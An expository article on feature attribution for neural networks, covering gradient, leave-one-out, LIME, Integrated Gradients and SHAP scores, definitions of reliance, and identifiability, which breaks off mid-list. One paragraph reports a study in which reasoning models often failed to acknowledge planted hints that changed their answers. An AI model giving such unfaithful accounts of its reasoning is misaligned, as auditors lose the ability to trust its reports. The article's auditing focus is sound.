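# When the Inputs a Neural Network Relies On Can Be Identified

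## Attribution scores and three versions of the question

Feature attribution means scoring each input of a predictive model for its part in the model's output. The inputs may be fields in a table, pixels in an image, words in a text or documents in a chatbot's prompt. A bank can use the scores to explain why it refused a loan, and a biologist can use them to pick genes for further testing. Auditors use them to check whether a model is accurate for reasons that will still hold after deployment.

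A trained neural network is a fixed function $f$ that takes $d$ inputs, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a number $f(x)$, such as the probability of a disease. The function depends on input $i$ if changing $x_i$ alone changes the output for at least one possible $x$. The relevant set, or support, $S$ contains all the inputs on which $f$ depends, and $s$ is its size. For $f(x) = 3x_2 - x_7$ with $d = 1000$, the relevant set is $S = \{2, 7\}$ and $s = 2$. This sense of reliance is enough to state the problem, and the next section compares narrower ones.

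### Why auditors want the relevant set

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same manner, with positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Half of the networks' predictive performance disappeared on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps of the important regions often highlighted the printed markers that show which side of the body is which, and the style of these markers differed between the two collections. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and the other marker lowered them, by significantly more than swaps of random patches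 of the same size. (Here it makes sense to count the whole marker as one input. Almost every single pixel belongs to $S$, and knowing so helps nobody.)

A classifier can also inherit this kind of fault from a component that someone else trained. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a general-purpose medical image model. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but its false positive rate was 40% on the more varied of its two data sources. PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-positive images as similar because both had text annotations.

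Recent systems have related problems. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease finding to a healthy X-ray, and the predictions for other findings changed in every model tested. Some of that change may be legitimate, because the edits sometimes added other findings too. When the researchers asked for fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of cases.

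With chatbots, the suspect input is often a sentence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added a remark to multiple-choice questions saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thinks the answer is X. In three small open models, all three sources raised the probability of X, and the professor raised it most. In the two models they tested further, the probability rose substantially even when they told the model that the source was never right. A model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal such influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in 498 questions for 12 reasoning models. When a hint changed an answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Auditors therefore want a way to find the deciding inputs without relying on the model's own account.

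### Five ways to score an input

Most attribution methods in use today descend from work published between 2014 and 2017. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly:

$$\text{gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute value of the gradient to draw heatmaps over images in 2014. The gradient can mislead because it describes the network's behavior only near $x$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although only the input could have raised the output.

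Leave-one-out scores avoid this by taking a large step. They replace one input with a reference value $x'_i$, keep the rest, and record the change:

$$\text{leave-one-out}_i = f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x'_i, \dots, x_d).$$

The reference input $x'$, called the baseline, may be a black image, a vector of zeros or an average case. Zeiler and Fergus applied the idea to images in 2014 by sliding a grey patch across a picture. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the size of the patch strongly affects the resulting map, because in a nonlinear network the effect of removing several inputs together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

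LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many random combinations of inputs, runs the model on each altered case $z$, and fits a linear rule to the results. With $z'_i = 1$ if input $i$ was kept and 0 if it was removed, the scores are the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2,$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to cases close to $x$ and at most $K$ of the weights may differ from zero. To choose those $K$ inputs, LIME uses the Lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero and a standard tool of high-dimensional statistics. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. One of the words with high weight was "Posting", which comes from the message headers. It occurred in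 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the case being explained:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the flat example above, with a baseline of 0, the single input receives the full score of 1.

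SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Let $v(T)$ be the expected output when only the inputs in a set $T$ are known. The score of input $i$ is the average amount by which learning $x_i$ changes this expectation, over all orders in which the inputs could become known:

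$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(d - |T| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over all sets $T$ that leave out $i$, so an exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ sets. Practical methods estimate the sum from a sample. The value of $v$ also depends on how the unknown inputs are drawn. The conditional version draws them from their distribution given the known inputs, while the interventional version draws them without regard to the known inputs. The two versions generally give different scores when inputs are correlated. For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ with independent inputs, they agree, and the score is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$.

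Attribution methods can give very different scores even when all are computed correctly. For example, let $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and consider the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the gradient and the leave-one-out score are both 1 for each input, although the output rose by only 1 in total. Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each input one half. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that moving the baseline to $(1, 0)$ changes the Integrated Gradients scores to 0 and 1, because only the second input now differs from the baseline. The relevant set is $\{1, 2\}$ in every case, so a score of zero does not prove that the network ignores an input. Later sections describe theorems on how little some scores can establish.

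### Three problems under one name

The question "which inputs matter?" is ambiguous partly because it can refer to different functions. One version, the *target problem*, is about the world. Let $Y$ be a target such as a patient's diagnosis, and let $g(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ be its average among cases with inputs $x$. The problem is to find which inputs $g$ depends on, given $n$ noisy examples $(x, y)$. The classical statistical theory of support recovery answers this question.

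The other two versions concern one fixed network. In the *records problem*, the investigator has a log of cases and the network's outputs, $(x, f(x))$, and wants to find the relevant set of $f$. In the *access problem*, the aim is the same, but the investigator may also run the network on inputs they choose, called queries, or read its weights, the numbers set by training. Most audits pose one of these two problems, since the auditor is judging a finished model. DeGrave and colleagues made queries when they swapped the markers, and so did Guo and colleagues when they changed the dog to a professor.

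The available methods depend on the kind of access to the model. Leave-one-out, LIME and sampled SHAP require querying it. The gradient and Integrated Gradients require derivatives, which are easy to compute from the weights but otherwise take many queries with slightly changed inputs to approximate. None of the five can be run as defined with only recorded inputs and predictions. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a system that estimates scores from such records. According to the paper, scores faithful to the model rather than to the data are unavailable without further access.

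The functions $f$ and $g$ can depend on different inputs. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease. Two tests, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each give the correct result for 95% of the sick and 95% of the healthy, and their errors are independent. The clinic's network returns the first result, $f(x) = x_1$, and ignores the second test, which predicts the disease equally well. The target $g$ depends on both tests, since the chance of disease is 99.7% when both are positive but 50% when only the first is. So the relevant set of $g$ is $\{1, 2\}$ and that of $f$ is $\{1\}$. An auditor who only compared the second test with the network's output would find them equal for 90.5% of patients and might well conclude that the network uses that test. But for the other 9.5%, the tests disagree and the output always matches the first, which shows that the network doesn't use the second.

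If the second test had been an exact copy of the first, an investigator could not have distinguished $f(x) = x_1$ from $f(x) = x_2$ using any log of patients, however long. One query with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ would distinguish them. The ability to choose inputs is the main difference between the records problem and the access problem, but the investigator may then be running the network on a case that never occurs.

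Both differ from the target problem because their data are noisy. If two patients differ in one measurement and in their diagnosis, we learn very little from comparing them, since the diagnoses may differ by chance. A network with fixed weights normally returns the same output for the same input, so two evaluations that differ only in $x_i$ and give different outputs prove that $i$ is in $S$. Chatbots that draw their answers at random are an exception, so Guo and colleagues ran each prompt 200 or 500 times to estimate the probabilities they compared.

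The classes of candidate functions also differ. Support recovery theory usually assumes that $g$ is simple, most often a weighted sum of a few inputs, but an auditor can rarely assume this of $f$. A network might respond to a certain word only when a rare phrase appears elsewhere in the prompt. A log without that phrase would not show the dependence, and ordinary queries might not reveal it either. Two evaluations may be enough to show that an input is relevant, but showing that it is irrelevant requires either an assumption about the class of functions or an examination of the weights.

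Real models show the same gap between $f$ and $g$ as the two tests. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on a dataset in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag in the corner. Both were highly accurate on horses. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the verdict "horse" in one, an older type of classifier, and left the verdict of the other, a deep neural network, virtually unchanged. The tag predicted horses equally well for both. (The neural network had a shortcut of its own: it recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders.)

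Conversely, a model can depend on an input that has no statistical association with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) discusses such inputs, called suppressor variables, which help a model to cancel noise in another input. For example, if $x_1$ is a signal plus a disturbance and $x_2$ is the disturbance alone, a good model computes $x_1 - x_2$, even though $x_2$ by itself carries no information about the target.

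Statisticians have begun to give the two quantities separate symbols. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) writes $\psi_j$ for the importance of variable $j$ in the population and $\phi_j$ for its importance to the fitted model, and calls the difference between them model error. In the simulations of *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026), the two were about the same size when the fitted model matched the true conditional average, but could differ materially when it did not. An auditor does not know whether the model fits well, and so cannot assume that the two are close.

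Which score does better also depends on the problem, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP score, and set the top-ranked inputs to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one, because the interventional ranking gives credit only to inputs that the model uses. For a target problem, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise, and fitted a Lasso model. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it gave some credit to genes that the Lasso had left out but that were correlated with genes it used.

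Spreading credit this way is an error if the question is about the model. Chen and colleagues also fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, but conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with inputs the model uses.

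## What it means for a network to rely on an input

Whether conditional SHAP was wrong to credit body mass index in the last example depends on what it means to rely on an input. At least four definitions are in use, and they can give different answers for the same network and case.

### Four definitions

Let $x_{-i}$ stand for all the inputs except $x_i$, and let $X$ be a random case from the data distribution, the distribution of cases that the network meets in use. The broadest definition, *dependence anywhere*, is the one behind the relevant set $S$. As a formula, it requires that

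$$f(x_i, x_{-i}) \neq f(x'_i, x_{-i}) \quad \text{for some } x_i,\ x'_i \text{ and } x_{-i}.$$

A network can depend on an input even if the combination of values that shows this is implausible. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) mentions the combination of an age below 16 and a driver's license. Suppose a network outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for everything else. It depends on both age and license, but if no such person exists, it outputs 0 for every real person.

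*Dependence on the data* leaves impossible combinations out of account. It requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X) \mid X_{-i}\bigr)\bigr] > 0.$$

To compute the left side, take a real case and keep every input except $x_i$. Let $x_i$ vary as it does among cases that share those values, and record the variance of the output. Then average this variance over all cases. *Floodgate* (2020) uses the same quantity, under the name mMSE gap, to measure importance for a noisy target $Y$. There it is the rise in the smallest achievable mean squared error when the input is no longer available. If $Y$ is the network's own output, the smallest error with all inputs is zero, and the gap reduces to the expected variance above. It is zero exactly when some function of the other inputs matches $f$ on practically every case. (*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) proves a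 matching lemma for targets with independent noise.)

Dependence on the data implies dependence anywhere, but the license example shows that the converse fails. Engineered inputs can make the two definitions diverge completely. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset with two standard normal inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a third, $x_3 = x_1x_2$. Any two of the three determine the remaining one, except when a value is exactly zero, which has probability zero. The expected variance is therefore zero for all three inputs whatever function the network computes, even $f = x_1$. So a zero means only that the other inputs are enough to reproduce the outputs. Exact copies of an input have the same effect, as the next section explains.

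For a single decision, a narrower definition is available. *Dependence at this input* holds for the case $x$ if

$$f(x'_i, x_{-i}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for some } x'_i,$$

with the other inputs left as they are in that case. A leave-one-out score tries one replacement value, so a nonzero score proves dependence at this input. A score of zero rules it out only if $x_i$ has no other possible value, as with a yes-or-no field.

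*Sufficient sets* turn the problem around and look for inputs that are enough to hold the output in place. Let $f$ return a class, such as "refuse". A set $A$ of inputs is $\delta$-sufficient for the case $x$ if

$$\Pr\bigl[f(x_A, Z_{\bar A}) = f(x)\bigr] \geq \delta,$$

where the inputs in $A$ keep their values from $x$ and $Z$ supplies random values for the rest. With $\delta = 1$ the guarantee is exact. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) draws the random values uniformly. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) allows other distributions and also defines a global version, which averages the probability over cases. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) the same sets have the name "δ-relevant sets", which invites confusion with the relevant set $S$.

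A slightly weaker guarantee can need far fewer inputs. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* shows that even a 0.999999-sufficient set can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest exact one. Its example is a linear classifier with weight 1,000 on one input and weight 1 on each of the others. To see how this works, suppose that there are 1,000 light inputs, that every input is 0 or 1, and that the classifier answers yes when the weighted sum reaches 1,400. In the case at hand, all inputs are 1. The heavy input alone contributes 1,000, and random values for the others add about 500 and almost never less than 400. So the heavy input is sufficient with a probability above 0.999999, while an exact guarantee needs 400 more inputs. One auditor could report a single input and another could report 401, and both would be right. (Finding the smallest such set is also computationally hard in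 general, as a later section shows.)

### When either reason would have been enough

Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan if the applicant has a low income ($x_1 = 1$) or a past default ($x_2 = 1$), so that $f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$. An applicant with both problems asks why the bank refused. Changing either field alone does not change the decision, because $f(0,1) = f(1,0) = 1$. Both leave-one-out effects are therefore zero, and the network depends on neither field at this input. Taken literally, this means that neither field mattered. Yet the network depends on both fields somewhere in its input space. It also depends on both fields within the data if the bank sees applicants with each problem alone and applicants with neither.

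Shapley values avoid this odd result. Using the fixed-baseline value function that Sarpong and Commey describe, with a baseline of 0, we get $v(\emptyset) = 0$ and $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. The field that becomes known first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each field comes first in half of the orders, so

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

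But the scores at $(1,1)$ were also one half each for the previous section's $f = x_1x_2$, which here would refuse only applicants with *both* problems. An applicant with both problems could get the loan by solving one of them under this AND rule, but would have to solve both under the OR rule. Only the leave-one-out effects reflect this difference, since they are 1 each under AND and 0 each under OR.

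Sufficient sets also distinguish the two rules. Under OR, each field alone is exactly sufficient for the refusal, so there are two smallest sufficient sets and no reason to prefer one. Under AND, only the pair is exactly sufficient. The choice of $\delta$ still needs care. If each field is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the OR rule refuses three quarters of the time, so the empty set is already sufficient at $\delta = 0.75$.

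*Unifying Formal Explanations* pairs sufficient sets with contrastive ones. A set of inputs is contrastive if varying them while all other inputs stay fixed changes the output with more than a chosen probability. For the refused applicant, the smallest contrastive set is $\{1, 2\}$ under OR, and either $\{1\}$ or $\{2\}$ under AND. Contrastive sets extend dependence at this input from single inputs to groups, and the smallest ones list what the applicant would have to change.

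### Two versions of the Shapley value

When inputs are correlated, there is a dispute about Shapley values themselves. Let $f = x_1$, let both inputs be standard normal with correlation 0.9, and consider the case $(1,1)$. The conditional and interventional versions agree that $v(\emptyset) = 0$ and $v(\{1\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. They differ on $v(\{2\})$, the expected output when only $x_2 = 1$ is known. The conditional version uses the correlation, so the expected value of $x_1$ is 0.9. The interventional version ignores it and gets 0. The conditional scores are then

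$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.9) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.45,$$

and the interventional scores are 1 and 0.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version on causal grounds. They distinguish the real features of a person or an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Age and blood pressure may be linked in patients, but we can type any number into either field. The inputs cause the output, so to measure the effect of one input we should set it and leave the others at their usual distribution. In the example, the conditional version gives 0.45 to an input that $f$ does not depend on anywhere. The interventional version always gives such an input zero. Chen and colleagues point out that the Dummy axiom requires this, and they describe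 the interventional version as "true to the model".

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional version fundamentally unsound. With two inputs, its scores are the average of the scores under two opposite causal assumptions. In the example, the scores would be 1 and 0 if $x_1$ caused $x_2$, and 0.1 and 0.9 if $x_2$ caused $x_1$, so the averages are 0.55 and 0.45. But neither assumption need be true, because the correlation may come from a common cause.

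Kumar and colleagues show that conditional scores also depend on which inputs the auditor chooses to list. For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with two independent inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, each input gets a conditional score of 0.375. Adding a copy of $x_2$ to the list doesn't change the network's outputs, but it raises the score of $x_1$ to 0.417 and gives $x_2$ and its copy 0.167 each.

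The main argument for the conditional version is that the interventional version runs the network on inputs unlike any in its training data. In the dataset with $x_3 = x_1x_2$, it combines the $x_1$ and $x_2$ of one case with the $x_3$ of another. Training did nothing to make the output sensible on such inputs, so the interventional scores partly reflect behavior that no user will encounter.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how much mixing values from different cases can distort explanations. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each. In 99% of cases, all inputs were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five inputs were close to one of these values and the rest were close to the other. They fitted an outlier detector, which classified every case correctly. A good explanation of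 an outlier should therefore give the five highest scores to the first five inputs. The interventional scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest, because mixing values had created artificial outliers that distorted the averages. The conditional scores failed far less often.

In their second experiment, on discrimination, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional scores can hide a bias. A defender of interventional scores could answer that the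 new network had stopped using the sex field. I see no contradiction, since a network can reproduce a pattern related to sex through other inputs that are correlated with it.

When the network predicts well, the conditional scores measure how much information each input carries about the target, which is what Chen and colleagues mean by "true to the data". Frye and colleagues show that, as $f$ approaches the true probability of the target, $v(T)$ approaches the probability of the target given the inputs in $T$ alone. They checked this with a model that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten inputs, and the resulting gains in accuracy agreed with the conditional scores of the full model.

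*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) says the choice between the interventional and conditional versions is still "not a settled matter" and argues that they estimate different quantities. Recent releases of widely used software, such as TreeSHAP, default to the interventional version. Gnasso derives confidence intervals for a conditional importance over the whole dataset. In simulations with 500 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs. But this importance can give credit to an input that the function doesn't use. For $f = x_1$ with correlation 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, it is 0.595 for $x_1$ and 0.405 for $x_2$, and more data would only make the estimates of these values more precise. The expected variance that defines dependence on the data is 0.19 for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$, so it identifies the right input,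 although the correlation reduces the amount.

The interventional version is therefore better suited to questions about the network itself. A nonzero interventional score, unlike a nonzero conditional score, proves that the input is in $S$. The size of an interventional score is less reliable when the inputs are strongly correlated.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

Neither version resolves the case of suppressor variables. In the previous section's example, $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, the target is the signal $s$, and the best rule is $f = x_1 - x_2$. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker for a disease might have a different normal level in men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician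 who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex.

By the definitions above, the network relies on $x_2$. Changing $x_2$ alone always changes the output, so there is dependence anywhere and at every input. If $s$ and $n$ are independent standard normal variables, the expected variance of $f$ given $x_1$ is one half, so there is also dependence on the data. Yet the output equals $s$, which is statistically independent of $x_2$, so a log of cases would show no correlation between the output and $x_2$. Both kinds of Shapley value can credit $x_2$. At $x = (0, -1)$, where the output is 1, the interventional scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, and the conditional scores are one half each.

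Haufe, Wilming and colleagues regard such credit as an error. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* they propose the *statistical association property*, under which a method may give an input nonzero importance only if that input is statistically associated with the target. They argue that attribution needs this property to serve its usual purposes. Without it, an expert who checks a model against medical knowledge might reject a sound model because the attribution method highlights an input unrelated to the disease, and a scientist might follow a false lead. They list gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP among the methods that violate the property. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both the target and another input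 and so create a spurious association between them.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, built a method on this position, called PatternLocal. It starts from a local linear approximation of the network, such as the one LIME produces, with weights $w$. It then applies the approximation $\tilde y = w \cdot x$ to real training cases near the one being explained, and scores each input by how strongly it varies together with $\tilde y$:

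$$a_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, \tilde y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilizes the estimate and nearby cases count for more. In the suppressor example $\tilde y = s$, so with $\lambda = 0$ the scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which small block shapes determined the class and smoothed background noise created suppressor pixels. On the nonlinear tasks, it generally located the shapes better than the other methods. But when the shapes could move and rotate against smoothed noise, it did no better, and sometimes worse, than simple edge detectors, which do not use the network at all. The test also counts only the shapes' pixels as correct, so a method loses points for reporting a background pixel that the network uses. Good results therefore show that PatternLocal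 finds inputs associated with the target, not that it finds the inputs in $S$. PatternLocal also needs representative training cases near the one being explained, and images that are aligned with one another.

The association property also has a problem with inputs that matter only in combination. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coin flips, and let the target be 1 when they differ. Each input alone is independent of the target, so the property allows neither to receive importance, although together they determine the target. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one input at a time is insufficient for this reason. Their alternative uses causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values suggest that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it offers another explanation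 for a high reading. Their version calculates what would happen if someone set the blood sugar level instead of observing it, and breakfast gets no importance. The calculation requires a causal diagram of the data, which an auditor may not have.

A defender of the standard methods can reply that the network does use suppressors. Much of the disagreement arises because "feature" has two meanings, which Janzing and colleagues separate. *Explainable AI needs formalization* observes that, in a noise-free example like this one, interventions on the suppressor would not affect the output. That is true if the noise itself changes, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ then change together, but changing only the number in the field $x_2$ does change the output. Wilming and colleagues distinguish the inputs that influence the model, here $\{1, 2\}$, from the inputs related to the target, here $\{1\}$. The remaining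 dispute is mostly about which set should be called important.

Anyone who has to maintain the network needs the first set. Suppose a hospital replaces the sensor behind $x_2$, and the new one records unrelated noise of the same variance. The output becomes $s + n - x_2$, whose error has variance 2, compared with 1 if the network had used $x_1$ alone. If an attribution method had given $x_2$ a score of zero, the hospital would have had no warning of this. *Explainable AI needs formalization* also grants that a developer may want to know all the inputs a model uses, for instance to remove the others.

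### Matching the definition to the audit

An auditor should therefore choose the definition before choosing the method.

| Audit question | What to establish |
|---|---|
| Can this field ever change a decision? | Dependence anywhere |
| Does the field add anything to the others in the cases the network meets? | Dependence on the data |
| Would this applicant have received a different answer if one field had been different? | Dependence at this input, or a contrastive set if several fields must change together |
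| Which facts were enough for this decision? | A sufficient set, with $\delta$ and the distribution of the other inputs stated |
| How should we divide this output among the inputs the network uses? | Interventional Shapley values, with the baseline stated |
| Do the network's outputs carry information about a protected attribute? | Association between the attribute and the output; conditional Shapley values can help to reveal it |
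| Which measurements are related to the disease? | Association with the target, alone or in combination with other inputs |

An audit for discrimination usually needs more than one test. The diagnostic model that corrects for sex uses the sex field, but its output need not be associated with sex. After the census network's extra training, the field's score was zero, but the network's predictions still carried much the same information about sex. Testing only for use of the field would miss the census network, and testing only for association could miss the diagnostic model.

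## When the evidence determines the answer

After choosing what to establish, an auditor needs to check whether the available evidence could establish it. If the evidence fits two different answers equally well, no method can reliably choose between them, and more evidence of the same kind doesn't help. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" for this subject in 1949, to separate the errors that come from a finite sample from the limits that would remain with infinitely many observations.

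### Question, candidates and evidence

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, build their definition from three parts, which carry over directly to networks. There is a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate functions that the investigator considers possible. Each candidate $f$ would produce some evidence $E(f)$, and each gives some answer $Q(f)$ to the question. The question is identifiable if candidates with the same evidence always give the same answer:

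$$E(f) = E(f') \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f) = Q(f') \quad \text{for all } f, f' \in \mathcal{F}.$$

$Q(f)$ may be the whole relevant set $S$, or only whether $S$ contains a particular input. In the records problem, $E(f)$ is the joint distribution of the inputs and the network's outputs, which we could learn from an endless log. In the access problem, $E(f)$ also includes the outputs at points the investigator chose.

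A change to any of the three parts can change the verdict. Suppose that a network has three inputs, that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the log, that $x_3$ varies independently, and that the output always equals $x_1$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only linear functions, the log proves $x_3$ irrelevant, since any weight on $x_3$ would make the output vary with it. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains all functions, the log cannot exclude

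$$f(x) = x_1 + (x_1 - x_2)\,x_3,$$

which depends on $x_3$ but returns $x_1$ in every recorded case. A more modest question is identifiable in both classes: whether the network uses at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$. It must, because the output varies even among cases with the same $x_3$.

Identifiability therefore depends on the whole task, not only on the network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) emphasizes. Adding queries can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, and widening the class of candidates can only enlarge it. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of an arbitrary one. With linear candidates in the example above, that means listing three possible relevant sets: $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1, 2\}$.

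### The two-point argument

A short proof shows what happens to any method that insists on a single answer. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be two candidates that produce the same evidence but have different relevant sets, $S_0$ and $S_1$. A method takes the evidence, possibly tosses some coins, and returns a set $\hat S$. Since the evidence has the same distribution under both candidates, so does $\hat S$. Let $p_0$ be the probability that $\hat S = S_0$ and $p_1$ the probability that $\hat S = S_1$. The method cannot return both sets at once, so $p_0 + p_1 \leq 1$, and at least one of the two probabilities is no more than one half. Hence

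$$\max\bigl\{\Pr(\hat S \neq S_0 \text{ under } f_0),\ \Pr(\hat S \neq S_1 \text{ under } f_1)\bigr\} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The proof holds for any number of cases in the log and any method, whether a regression, a SHAP analysis of a model fitted to the log, or an expert's judgment. The bound cannot be improved, because tossing a coin between $S_0$ and $S_1$ gives an error of exactly one half. With $k$ candidates that have $k$ different relevant sets, the same reasoning gives a worst-case error of at least $1 - 1/k$.

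This is the extreme case of a standard tool in statistics, Le Cam's two-point method. If the evidence has distribution $P_0$ under one candidate and $P_1$ under the other, the worst-case error is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)\bigr),$$

where the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ give to the same event. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) applies it to the problem of finding out from unreliable readings whether a list of bits contains a 1. The proof compares a list of zeros with a list that has a single 1. If each reading is wrong 40% of the time, one reading of the bit that differs gives a distance of 0.2, so the worst-case error is at least 0.4. Further readings increase the distance and the bound falls. When two candidates produce identical evidence, the distance is zero for any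 amount of data and the bound stays at one half.

The bound applies to the worst case. An auditor who knows, from a source other than the log, that developers nearly always use one field and not the other may guess correctly most of the time.

### Exact copies

As the first section showed, if $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, we cannot use a log to distinguish $f(x) = x_1$ from $f(x) = x_2$. Their average, $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)$, fits just as well. The relevant sets of these three functions are $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1, 2\}$, so any method that uses only the log errs on at least one of them with probability at least 2/3. For every real number $c$, the function $x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)$ also fits equally well, so the weight on $x_2$ could be any real number.

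A preference for simple functions rules out the mixtures, which use two inputs, but leaves both $x_1$ and $x_2$ as candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that when two internal parts of a network both copy its input, no preference that treats the two parts alike can single out one of them. The same holds for copied inputs, because swapping them does not change the log.

It might seem safer to avoid choosing and give each input a degree of importance. Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, show that this fails too. Their result uses the *Markov boundary*, a set of inputs that carries all the available information about the output and has no smaller subset that does so. With exact copies, $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ are both Markov boundaries. Wang and Wang ask four things of a measure of strength:

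- The distribution of the data determines it.
- If there is only one Markov boundary, inputs outside it get zero.
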